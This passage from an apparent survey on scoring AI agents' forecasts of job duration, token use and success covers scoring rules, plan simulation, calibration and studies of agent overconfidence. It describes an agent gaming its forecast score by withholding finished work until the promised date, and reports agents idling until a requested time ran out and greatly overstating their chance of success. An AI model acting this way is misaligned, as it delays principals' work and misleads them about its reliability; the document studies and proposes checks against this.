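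The average rewards that Lin and colleagues list for the untrained models can't come from the range formula alone. The formula gives 0 for a miss and at most 1 for a hit, so the average can't exceed the hit rate, yet one model has a hit rate of 8.8% and an average reward of 0.313. That column is therefore not a reliable measure of how good the ranges were. Asking for a P10 and a P90 and applying the Winkler score would avoid most of these problems.

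### Scoring by what decisions would have cost

Principals care about scores because bad forecasts lead to targets that cause losses, and an evaluator can measure those losses directly. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) set out the steps in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. The evaluator specifies the loss from each decision under each outcome, finds the decision with the lowest expected loss under the forecast, and scores the forecaster by the loss that decision actually caused. Any score built this way is proper, because an agent can't lower its expected loss by misreporting the distribution used to calculate the decision.

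To score planning reports, the evaluator can invent principals with different critical ratios, set each one's target to the matching quantile, and add up their losses. The table does this for three agents forecasting the migration. The first gives the correct quantiles, the second has the right median but assumes a log standard deviation of 0.3, and the third answers "10 days" at every quantile level. For every principal, the cost of one day of overrun and the cost of one idle day add up to $5,000.

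| Critical ratio | Correct quantiles | Spread too narrow | "10 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $7,500 | $8,100 | $10,600 |
| 0.5 | $13,500 | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| 0.8 | $12,200 | $13,400 | $16,500 |
| 0.9 | $8,800 | $11,200 | $17,500 |
| 0.95 | $5,900 | $8,900 | $18,000 |
| Total (rounded) | $48,000 | $55,000 | $76,000 |

The agents do equally well for a principal whose late and idle days cost the same. For a principal with a ratio of 0.95, costs are 50% higher with the narrow forecast and three times as high with the point estimate. A single average hides this difference, so the separate rows are worth keeping.

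Laio and Tamea (2007), in *Verification tools for probabilistic forecasts of continuous hydrological variables*, recommend plotting the cost against the ratio for the same reason. They prove that averaging the cost over all ratios from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives the CRPS. They distrust that average for floods because half of its weight goes to cases they consider unrealistic, where protection costs more than half of the loss it prevents. They tested four methods on a flood of the Tanaro river in Italy. The two methods that gave distributions beat the two that gave single values, most clearly where losses were large compared with the cost of protection. An evaluator of planning agents could instead weight the ratios to match the principals who will use the agents. If most of them fear overruns more than idle time, the upper quantiles should count for more.

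Some principals face a fixed deadline and can only accept or refuse the job. With a critical ratio of 0.8, such a principal accepts if the P80 is no later than the deadline. It loses 0.8 if it accepts a job that runs late and 0.2 if it refuses one that would have finished in time. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, prove that every sound score for a quantile is a weighted mixture of these accept-or-refuse losses at different deadlines. Their Murphy diagram plots the average loss at each deadline. If one agent's curve is never above another's, that agent is at least as good under every sound score. If the curves cross, which agent is better depends on the deadlines that principals face.

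A forecast that scores well overall can also be poor for a particular decision. Gerding and colleagues imagined dividing 15,000 units of medical supplies among the American states using forecasts of COVID-19 admissions for 3 January 2022. One model ranked second of ten on the weighted interval score but eighth when ranked by how much need its allocation would have left unmet, because that allocation sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. Over 13 weeks the two rankings were broadly similar, though no individual team's model did better than dividing the supplies by population. A principal sharing one team of engineers among several projects has the same kind of problem and needs to know which projects will need more help than others.

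A simulated principal may need a quantile the agent didn't report, such as a P85 when the report has only a P80 and a P90. The evaluator then needs a rule for estimating it, and Gerding and colleagues show that the score is no longer proper if the evaluator announces that rule only after the forecasts are in. Agents therefore need to know the rule before they forecast, or else supply the decision itself.

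### Calibration first, then informativeness

Jørgensen proposes judging estimates by how informative they are, provided they are calibrated. This extends the advice to make ranges as narrow as calibration allows by also considering whether a planner gives wider ranges for jobs that turn out harder to predict.

He tried this on 28 software professionals who had each estimated 30 maintenance tasks. One group gave 90% intervals. The other gave the probability that the effort would fall between half and double their estimate, from which he derived 90% intervals. The first group's intervals contained the actual effort 24 percentage points less often than they should have, while the second group's were off by only 2. But the second group's intervals were also wider, at 1.38 times their midpoint against 1.12, and neither group gave wider intervals for the tasks it misjudged most. The second group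 also had a better average CRPS, which combines calibration and sharpness, but by a much smaller margin, 3.92 against 4.28.

Jørgensen leaves open how much calibration a planner may give up for informativeness. A proper score sets that balance automatically but doesn't show what went wrong, so it's best to rank agents by score and use coverage and width to explain the ranking. It also helps to record where each outcome fell in its forecast, as a percentile. A migration that takes 20 days, for instance, falls at the 88th percentile. For a calibrated agent, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. If too many are near 0 and 100, the forecasts are too narrow, and if too many are near 100 alone, the agent is too optimistic.

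### How the sample can mislead

All of these checks need many finished jobs, and long jobs are slow to collect. With 100 independent tasks and true coverage of 90%, the observed coverage has a standard error of 3 percentage points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1/100). Any result from 84% to 96% is therefore unremarkable, and narrowing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 tasks. High quantiles are even harder to check. An agent with a perfectly calibrated P95 has a 36% chance of seeing no overruns in 20 jobs, so a run of 20 without one is weak evidence about calibration.

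Severe overconfidence shows up sooner. The agent that halved the log standard deviation would give 80% intervals that contain only 48% of outcomes. In 20 migrations, about 10 outcomes would fall inside its intervals, compared with 16 for a calibrated agent.

Discarding unfinished jobs can make an overoptimistic agent look calibrated. Suppose a test stops at day 15 and the evaluator discards every migration still running, which removes the longest quarter. An agent reports 11.6 days as its P80, but that is really the P60. Among the migrations left in the sample, 80% finish within 11.6 days, so the agent's P80 looks correct.

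The evaluator should keep the unfinished jobs and record each as lasting 15 days. This distorts the mean but doesn't change any quantile below 15 days, so pinball loss still works for those levels. Scoring the higher quantiles requires a longer test. Lin and colleagues scored ranges only on runs that succeeded, which is legitimate if the agent understands that the range assumes success. But the results then don't measure how much a failing run would consume, and an agent that fails mostly on long tasks faces an easier test.

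**Agents that work to fit the forecast.** Proper scores assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Gerding and colleagues state this and exclude resources such as vaccines, which change how many people fall ill. An agent that plans a job and then carries it out can easily break the assumption. It could promise the migration for exactly day 21.6 and, if it finishes early, hold back the result until then. Its average CRPS would be 0.8 days, compared with 3.9 for an agent that forecasts honestly and delivers as soon as it finishes, but the average delivery time would rise from 12.0 days to 22.4.

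Scoring the speed and quality of the work separately would expose this. The forecast could also come from a copy of the agent that does not do the work, or be hidden from the agent that does. In the replay method that Lin and colleagues used, the forecasts could not affect the work, because the agents made them from logs of runs that had already ended.

**Repeated runs.** Running 20 tasks five times each gives 100 results, but they aren't independent. An agent that misjudges a task will probably miss on most of its five runs. If hits and misses within a task have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the standard error on 90% coverage is 5 percentage points instead of 3. If all five results for a task always agree, it is nearly 7. Forecasts made at successive steps of one run are even more correlated, because they all predict the same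 outcome. Lin and colleagues limited the number of forecasts they took from long coding runs partly for this reason. Evaluators can get realistic error bars by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs and forecasts, instead of individual results.

Misses can also cluster in time, for example after an update to the agent or to the systems it works on. Laio and Tamea point out that a simple coverage test can't detect this. If an agent's P90 held for 90 migrations and then failed for the next ten, its coverage would be exactly right, but its next P90 would be very unreliable.

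## How to build a distribution for a whole plan

A plan usually starts as a list of steps, but the principal needs quantiles for the whole job. An agent can estimate these quantiles by combining estimates of the steps, by applying the errors in its past estimates to a new estimate, or by learning from records of similar jobs. These methods need different data and fail in different ways, and all of them need care if the job might never succeed.

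### Why step estimates don't add up

The migration can be split into four equal steps: exporting, converting, loading and checking the data. If each step has a median of 2.5 days and a log standard deviation of 0.6, its P80 is 4.1 days, and the four P80s sum to 16.6 days. But if the steps are independent, the P80 of the total is just under 15 days, because quicker steps usually offset slow ones. The sum is right only if the steps are perfectly correlated, so that a slow export always comes with an equally slow load.

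Adding the medians instead underestimates the total. They sum to 10 days, while the median of the total is a little over 11 if the steps are independent. Long delays raise each step's mean to 3.0 days, and the mean of the total is the sum of those means, 12 days. The more independent steps a job has, the more closely its total clusters around its mean.

| Figure summed over the four steps | Sum (days) | Chance of finishing by then if steps are independent | Chance if steps move together |
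|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 7.0 | 6% | 27% |
| Median | 10.0 | 34% | 50% |
| Mean | 12.0 | 57% | 62% |
| P80 | 16.6 | 88% | 80% |
| P90 | 21.6 | 98% | 90% |

Splitting the plan into more steps makes this worse. With 20 equal, independent steps instead of four, the medians still sum to 10 days, but the chance of finishing by then drops to about 12%. The sum of the P80s becomes roughly the P99 for the whole plan.

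This is why the air vehicle estimate from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which added up the most likely costs of seven parts, had only about a 15% chance of being enough. Nearly nine-tenths of the gap between that sum and the mean comes from software, which might cost 9% less than its most likely figure or 48% more. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* describes a similar case. A house-building schedule with one duration per activity gave a completion date of 10 February, but the chance of finishing by then was about 7%, and the expected date was 25 February.

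Summing cautious estimates can be reasonable if the only aim is to avoid being late. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that postpones agents' work until the electricity supply is cleaner. A small language model splits each task into phases and estimates each phase's duration conservatively, and the tool reserves the total. On all six workloads tested, the total exceeded the actual time and the work met its deadline. But nobody knows which quantile such a total represents, so a principal can't judge whether the lower risk of being late is worth the idle time.

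### Simulating the plan

Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem by adding up durations instead of quantiles. The agent lists the steps, notes which must wait for others, and gives each step a probability distribution for its duration. A program draws one random duration per step, calculates how long the whole job would take, and records the result. After 10,000 repetitions, the 8,000th shortest total is the P80. For the migration, the random error in that figure is about a tenth of a day, so more repetitions would add little. *Probabilistic Estimation of Software Project Duration* (2016) describes a spreadsheet tool that works this way and stores the durations of finished projects to improve the inputs for later ones.

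The simulation also handles steps that run in parallel, where the job has to wait for the slowest. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, so the chance that both do is 36%. A third such test lowers it to 22%. One delivery milestone for a US Coast Guard ship had 57 paths leading into it. Even if each path had a 99% chance of being on time, independently of the rest, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance of being met on time.

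**Correlation between steps.** A simulation that draws every step independently usually makes the total look too predictable. In *One Number to Correlate Them All*, Harris (2023) warns that leaving out correlation significantly understates total risk. According to Harris, costs move together because one part can affect another directly, as when a wider missile needs more thermal coating, or because a common cause, such as a budget constraint, can affect all of them.

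The size of the error depends on the number of steps. If *n* steps each have variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their total is

n × v × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With *r* at 0.2, the standard deviation of the total is 1.26 times as large as in the independent simulation for four steps, and 2.6 times as large for 30 steps. An agent that writes a more detailed task list can therefore appear more certain without having learned anything.

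Agents will rarely have enough data to measure these correlations. In *Robust Default Correlation*, Smart (2014) explains that cost analysts often assume a correlation of 0.2–0.3, because most of the error comes from ignoring correlation altogether. With 30 steps, assuming independence understates the standard deviation by 62% if the true correlation is 0.2 and by 72% if it is 0.4.

Correlation shifts the upper quantiles most. When GAO added a correlation of 0.9 between related trades in the house-building schedule, the P50 moved by one day, from 25 to 24 February, but the P80 moved from 4 to 9 March. For steps that run in parallel, correlation raises the chance that all of them finish on time. If two tests each have a 60% chance of being on time, the chance that both are is 36% if they are independent and 60% if they always succeed or fail together.

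Simulating the common causes themselves is often easier. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, poor soil has a 25% chance of occurring and can lengthen the affected activities by up to 35%. When it occurs in a simulated project, it delays all of them, so nobody has to guess a correlation for each pair. The agent could likewise simulate the chance that it has underestimated the size of the database, which would slow all four steps. If such shared causes account for half the variance in each step's log duration, the P80 of the migration is about 16 days.

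Costs have common causes too. *ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) divides the cost of software written by agents into tokens, human oversight and infrastructure. Rejected work has to be redone and reviewed again, so token and oversight costs rise together. The model has no calibrated constants yet, so it is useful as a checklist of what to simulate but not as a source of numbers.

GAO notes that the ranges experts give have been shown to cover only 60–85% of possible outcomes. A simulation that treats those ranges as absolute limits carries the overconfidence into the total, and it leaves out any step the agent forgot. An agent's steps are also hard to separate. Each call to the model re-reads text left by earlier steps, so a long first step makes later steps use more tokens. This may help explain why *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) was more accurate before a run when it predicted total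 token use directly than when it combined predictions for separate segments.

### Using the errors of past estimates

An agent with a record of earlier estimates can build a distribution for the whole plan without estimating each step. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg assume that a new estimate will be wrong in the same way as past ones. They choose a measure of error, select finished projects that were about as uncertain as the new one, and apply the percentiles of those projects' errors to the new estimate.

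Their measure is the difference between actual and estimated effort, divided by the smaller of the two. A project that takes twice its estimate scores 1, and one that takes half its estimate scores −1. In their example, the 5th and 95th percentiles of past errors are −0.5 and 1.5, so an estimate of 100 hours gives a 90% interval of 67 to 250 hours. The ratio of actual to estimated effort is simpler to use and gives the same interval, because a higher ratio always means a higher score.

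Suppose the agent estimates 8 days for the migration. Half of its similar past jobs took up to 1.25 times its estimate, 80% took up to 2.07 times and 90% up to 2.70 times. Multiplying 8 days by these ratios gives a P50 of 10.0 days, a P80 of 16.6 and a P90 of 21.6. This works whether the agent meant "8 days" as a mode, a median or a hopeful guess, as long as it always means the same thing.

Jørgensen and Sjøberg tried the method on 145 software tasks, which they grouped by size and by how the estimate was made. They built each task's intervals from the errors of the other tasks in its group. The 90% intervals contained 85% of outcomes, and the 60% intervals contained 58%. When they assumed instead that errors followed a bell curve, the 60% intervals contained 81%, because most errors were small and a few were very large.

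Jørgensen and Sjøberg also asked 13 software professionals for 90% intervals for the effort a series of tasks would take, and told them the actual effort after each one. On the last five tasks, the professionals' intervals contained the outcome 68% of the time. Intervals calculated from each person's past errors did so 82% of the time, but their typical width was 2.8 times the estimate, compared with 1.3 times for the professionals' intervals. When the researchers narrowed the calculated intervals until they also contained the outcome 68% of the time, their typical width was still 1.7 times the estimate. The professionals evidently had some knowledge of which tasks were more uncertain, which the calculation from past errors left out. An agent that can tell a risky job from a routine one should therefore use that knowledge to choose which past jobs to compare with.

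The method assumes that future errors will resemble those on record. If an update has made the agent faster, its old errors will make the new quantiles too late. Jørgensen and Sjøberg allow the planner to remove the average past bias if there is good reason to think it has gone, though an optimistic planner could easily abuse this.

**Reference class forecasting**, a better-known method, grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. The planner identifies a class of similar finished projects and reads the quantiles from their results. To set a P80 budget for a public railway, the planner usually looks up how far earlier railways exceeded their budgets and raises the new budget by the overrun that only one in five exceeded. The arithmetic is nearly the same as Jørgensen and Sjøberg's, but other people made the estimates in the class. The method therefore suits an agent with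 no record of its own, though it doesn't reflect how well that agent estimates.

A planner can also ignore the estimate and use the class's durations directly, but this gives a wider spread. If migrations of all sizes have a median of 10 days and a log standard deviation of 1.0, the P80 is 23.2 days, compared with 16.6 for a forecast that accounts for this database's size. A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer cases. The agent should choose the class before looking at the results, because someone who wants a particular answer could otherwise pick a class that gives it.

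### Running similar jobs and fitting a model

For short tasks, an agent can do the work several times on a copy and record how long each run takes. This is practical for a ten-minute job but hardly ever for a ten-day one. Running one similar migration twenty times shows only how much the agent's performance varies from run to run, while running twenty similar migrations once each also captures the differences between databases.

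With enough records, the agent can instead fit a separate statistical model, such as Bassett and Koenker's quantile regression. This works even if the agent can't judge its own speed. But a flexible model can fit the quirks of the jobs it was trained on, so that 80% of those jobs finish within its P80 but far fewer new ones do.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration corrects this with finished jobs that the model has not seen. Suppose the model gives 12.9 days as the migration's P80, because it underestimates the spread, and 19 such jobs are available. The agent can then:

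1. get the model's P80 for each of the 19 jobs
2. divide each job's actual duration by that P80
3. sort the ratios and take the 16th smallest, since 80% of 19 + 1 is 16
4. multiply the new job's P80 by that ratio.

If the 16th ratio is 1.29, the corrected P80 is 16.6 days.

The new job's ratio will bring the total to 20. If the jobs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new ratio is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. The chance that it is no larger than the 16th smallest of the others is therefore 16 in 20, or 80%. This holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model gives quantiles that are later than necessary for some jobs. The original P80 could also come from a simulation or from the agent's own judgement.

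In general, with *n* finished jobs and a quantile at level τ, the agent takes the ratio at position (n + 1) × τ, rounded up. If that position is greater than *n*, the record is too short to support the quantile. A P90 needs at least nine jobs and a P95 at least 19. In Jørgensen and Sjøberg's experiment, each calculated interval rested on only five to nine past errors. By the same counting, even the full range from the lowest error to the highest would contain the next one only 67–80% of the time on average, so their 82% was slightly higher than expected.

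The 80% is also an average over many possible sets of 19 jobs. The true coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so 70% or 90% would not be surprising for any one set. With 100 jobs, the standard deviation falls to 4 points.

Exchangeability fails whenever the order of the jobs carries information. This happens when the agent is updated or when a principal schedules the easy migrations first. Even when exchangeability holds, coverage can be uneven, and *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns that hard cases may be under-covered. If half the jobs are small and 95% of those finish within their P80, only 65% of the large jobs could do so and the average would still be 80%. Calibrating large jobs separately would fix this but would need more records.

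An agent can respond to changing conditions by adjusting its quantile after every job. With a P90, it makes later quantiles more cautious after each overrun and slightly less cautious after each job that finishes in time. The first adjustment is nine times as large as the second, so the two balance when one job in ten overruns. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) extends this rule to agents whose runs may be stopped early to save money. If a run stops before reaching the predicted limit, nobody knows whether the limit would have held. Counting all such runs as overruns makes the limits too high, and ignoring them makes the limits too low.

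They choose at random, with known probabilities, which jobs to run as far as the limit. If a job had a one-in-four chance of being chosen, an overrun counts as four, to account for overruns that went unobserved. A further correction reduces the noise this creates. On software and document-retrieval tasks, coverage came close to the 90% target, and the limits were lower than those from a simpler calibrated method. The uncorrected model's limits failed far too often. The formal guarantee allows for some shortfall and covers only the average over all tasks, so it doesn't protect a principal whose jobs are unusually hard.

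### When the job may never finish

Maor Lotan and colleagues treat a task that the agent never solves as taking infinitely long. The same convention works for a whole plan. If a plan fails with probability *p*, the chance that it has finished by a given day is 1 − *p* times the chance for plans that succeed. The agent can therefore find the unconditional quantile at level τ by looking up the quantile for successful plans at level τ/(1 − *p*).

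With a 15% chance of failure, the P80 is about the 94th percentile of completion times among successful jobs (0.80/0.85 ≈ 0.94), which is 25.6 days. There is no P90, because the chance of success never exceeds 85%, however long the principal waits.

| Chance of never finishing | P50 (days) | P80 (days) | P90 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 |
| 5% | 10.4 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 20.8 | none |
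| 15% | 11.4 | 25.6 | none |
| 25% | 12.9 | none | none |

A substantial risk of failure may barely change the median, so an agent that reports only a P50 can leave out that risk without the number looking wrong.

An agent estimating these quantiles from records must separate jobs that failed from jobs that somebody stopped. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) does this for robots that move objects between bins. If an object falls out of reach, the time to success is infinite. If the session ends while the robot is still working, we know only that success would have taken longer than the time elapsed.

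The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, uses records of both finished and unfinished jobs. Suppose five of ten migrations finish by day 10, two are stopped on day 12 for lack of money, and one of the remaining three finishes on day 14. Half were unfinished after day 10, and two-thirds of those still being followed were unfinished after day 14, so the estimated chance of finishing by day 14 is 1 − 0.5 × 2/3, or 67%. Dropping the two stopped jobs would give 75%, and counting them as failures would give 60%. The estimate assumes that the stopped jobs had the same prospects as those that continued, so it will be too optimistic if people mostly stop jobs that are going badly.

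Published run times for agents often combine successful runs, failures and timeouts. *ClawBench* (2026) gave agents 153 everyday online tasks, each with a 30-minute limit. One agent, GLM-5, ran out of time on 48% of them, and its reported 90th percentile was 1,835 seconds, just over the time limit. GPT-5.4 looked much faster, with a median of 196 seconds, but many of its runs were quick failures. The median was 437 seconds for its successful runs and 188 seconds for its failed ones. A principal who wants to know how long a successful run will take should not use the combined figure.

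If the records cover only short jobs, the agent must also work out how the chance of failure grows with length. The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to fail in each further minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. The philosopher Toby Ord found that this fitted early data on AI agents well. On this assumption, an agent with an 85% chance of success on one job would have a 52% chance on a job four times as long. Later analyses suggested that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing different tasks can't establish this.

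The same pattern appears if some jobs are harder than others. Suppose half of all migrations never fail and the other half have a 30% chance of failing in each ten-day stretch. The agent completes 85% of jobs that last one stretch and 62% of those that last four, although the risk within each job never changes. Multiplying the 85% rate across four stretches would give only 52%. A simulation should therefore let a job's difficulty affect every step's chance of failure, just as it lets common causes affect every step's duration.

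**Adding a fallback.** In practice, a principal whose agent fails will find another way to get the work done, and the agent can include that in the forecast. Suppose the principal hires a contractor whenever the agent fails, and the migration is then complete on day 30. With a 15% chance of failure, the P80 is still 25.6 days, but the forecast now has a P90 of 30 days. The same calculation can include the contractor's fee, so that the cost quantiles cover the whole job.

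## How accurate agents are about their own time, cost and success

Every method of building a distribution starts from something the agent supplies or has left on record, such as an estimate for the whole job or a probability of failure. In tests that ask for such figures before work starts, recent agents usually overestimate how long they will take, underestimate how many tokens they will use and overestimate their chance of success. Nearly all of these tests asked for a single number, so they provide little direct evidence about agents' quantiles, but a principal can still build quantiles from the errors in those numbers.

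### Forecasts of time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran the largest test, with 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering exam questions, programming, office work and machine-learning research. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Claude Code and Codex are programs that give the models access to files and tools. Each agent forecast its time in one session and did the task in another, so it couldn't adjust its work to fit the forecast. The tasks had no time limit.

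| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times | 3 times |

The typical error is the same whether a forecast is double the actual time or half of it, while in the last column errors in opposite directions cancel out. With a typical error of 2.6, a task forecast to take 15 minutes might well take 6 minutes or 39.

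The forecasts rose with the length of the task. When a task took ten times as long as another, Fable's and Sol's forecasts were about eight times as high on average, and Astra's about 13 times. Sol's forecasts were therefore off mainly by a fairly constant factor of three, which a principal could divide out.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows how a low average error can mislead. They asked two older models to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, and both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close. Neither could tell long jobs from short ones, but Opus's jobs happened to take about as long as it usually guessed. In a follow-up with newer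 models, letting them read the documentation and try out the program before forecasting didn't consistently reduce the error.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested models on 68 much shorter tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a document, most of which took under 90 seconds. GPT-5's forecasts were on average 7 times too high and GPT-4o's 4.4 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated instead, with median forecasts of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration. Their forecasts also had no significant correlation with the actual times.

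Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, whose durations often differed by a factor of two to four. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, they did about as well as chance. In 11 pairs the task labelled harder was the quicker one, and GPT-5 got only two of these right. Garikaparthi takes this as a sign that GPT-5 judges duration by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is thin. The durations differed by less than 10% in four of the 11 pairs, and if four models guessed at random, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one got two or fewer right.

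The same study included six tasks with several steps and tools. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, but had forecast 6 to 26 times as long. GPT-4o completed only two. The four runs it did not complete lasted about ten minutes each, and its forecasts for three of them were too low. So an agent that usually overestimates its time can still underestimate the runs that go wrong, which matter most for a P90.

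### Keeping to a requested time

A principal could try to avoid forecasting by telling the agent how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by adding an instruction to work for the full length of a stated period, which ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task with three different periods.

Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. The difference remained when the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, so it came mainly from the models.

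Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.18 when it was given a time to aim for, and by a factor of 2.9 when it had to predict its own. But it didn't always use the time productively. The researchers read the records of 49 on-time Astra runs on tool-use tasks. In 11 the agent was still making progress near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and then paused until the time was up. The longest requested time was typically 16 times the shortest, but Astra's score was the same at both lengths on 64% of tasks and higher at the longer one on only 23%.

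A principal who turns a forecast into an instruction could therefore wait longer and get nothing for it.

### Remembering how long a job took

Agents are much better at reporting how long a finished job took, provided they can see some evidence. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 completed runs had taken. With a tool that showed the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. With only the session's record, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When they removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions. Without those, the three agents' typical errors were between factors of 1.4 and 2.0.

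In Garikaparthi's test, GPT-4o had no timestamps and reported "30 seconds" for runs that had lasted ten minutes. An agent that builds quantiles from its past jobs should therefore take their durations from logs, not from memory.

### Forecasts of tokens and money

Bai and colleagues had eight models forecast their token use three times for each of the 500 software problems described earlier (SWE-bench Verified). Before forecasting, the models could read the code and run the existing tests, but could not fix anything. Each forecast had separate figures for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes.

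The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for the output tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is little help in setting a budget because, if the relationship is linear, knowing the agent's forecast reduces the uncertainty about actual use, measured by standard deviation, by only 8%. The forecasts may still help identify jobs that are likely to be expensive, which is the use Bai and colleagues suggest.

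All eight models also used more tokens than they forecast on most problems. The gap was largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed low even when actual use reached millions. The prompt contained a worked example with a forecast of about 1.27 million tokens. To check whether it had lowered the forecasts, Bai and colleagues removed it for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that could still follow the instructions without it. The underestimates grew and the correlations fell, which rules out the example as the cause.

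Using more tokens to make a forecast didn't reliably improve it. Two of the older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task. Sonnet 4.5, whose forecasts correlated best with the actual values, used about a third as many, and GPT-5.2, which did moderately well, used under 6%. Human judgement wasn't a good guide to token use either. About 7% of the problems that experts thought would take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

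Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's forecasts of its total token use with a baseline that always gave the median of past runs, without looking at the problem. On problems from the same set, the model's forecasts missed by 152,000 tokens on average and the baseline missed by 179,000, so inspecting the problem reduced the average error by only 15%.

The twofold difference between runs that Bai and colleagues found is an average, and the 30-fold difference is an extreme, so the two are compatible. Running eight models four times on each of 500 problems gives 4,000 sets of four runs, and a single erratic set is enough to produce the 30-fold difference.

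The largest ratio, 30, suggests that some problems are far less predictable than others. If every problem had a log standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, as the average ratio implies, the largest ratio among 4,000 sets would usually be about 6. Bai and colleagues also found that the expensive problems varied most between runs. Differences between models may also explain some of the gap, since their average use varied widely. A principal who allows for a factor of two on every job will allow more than necessary on many and far too little on a few.

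### Forecasts of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models for the probability that an agent built on the same model would solve a software problem. They used 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set whose solutions change about four files on average. When asked before the agent started, each model could read the code but not run it. When asked after the agent finished, it could also see the proposed solution. In a variant of this second test, the researchers told the model to look for bugs before answering.

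| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast before the work | Average after the work | Average after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The paper's summary highlights agents that succeed 22% of the time but predict a 77% success rate. Those figures are for Gemini, which made the 77% prediction after the work. Before the work, when a principal would be deciding whether to start, its predictions averaged 99%.

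The forecasts also did little to separate the problems an agent would solve from those it would fail. Across pairs of one solved and one failed problem, GPT's forecasts before starting work gave the solved problem the higher probability of success 62% of the time, Claude's 64% and Gemini's 53%. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 100 problems, even the GPT and Claude results are hard to distinguish from chance.

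Overconfidence worsened the agents' Brier scores, on which lower is better. The forecasts made before the work scored 0.33 for GPT, 0.77 for Gemini and 0.34 for Claude. Using each model's actual overall success rate as the forecast for every problem would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. A principal wouldn't know those rates exactly in advance, but even a rough record of past successes would have been a better guide than the agent's forecast for each problem.

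Seeing the finished work didn't reliably improve the models' judgement and may have made it slightly worse. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a plausible solution, which then failed. Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their average estimates. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well. Claude's and Gemini's fell more for bad solutions, though the difference could be due to chance. Asking several models beforehand helped little, because all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of problems and were right in only 13% of those cases.

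In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, except among Claude models. The models chose which tasks to attempt roughly rationally given their estimated chances of success, so their poor choices came from overestimating those chances.

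Newer models may not be as overconfident. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's early experiments, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated the scores of their finished programs by about 20 percentage points on average. Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. But the researchers asked Opus 5 for its estimate in a separate message after the work, while they asked the older models in the original instructions, so the change in how they asked could explain some of the difference.

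An inflated chance of success distorts every quantile of completion time. Suppose the agent gives the migration a 64% chance of ever succeeding and the true chance is 27%, as with Claude in the table. The agent would report a P50 of 15.9 days, but there is no true P50 because the migration has less than a 50% chance of ever finishing.

### Why time comes out too high and tokens too low

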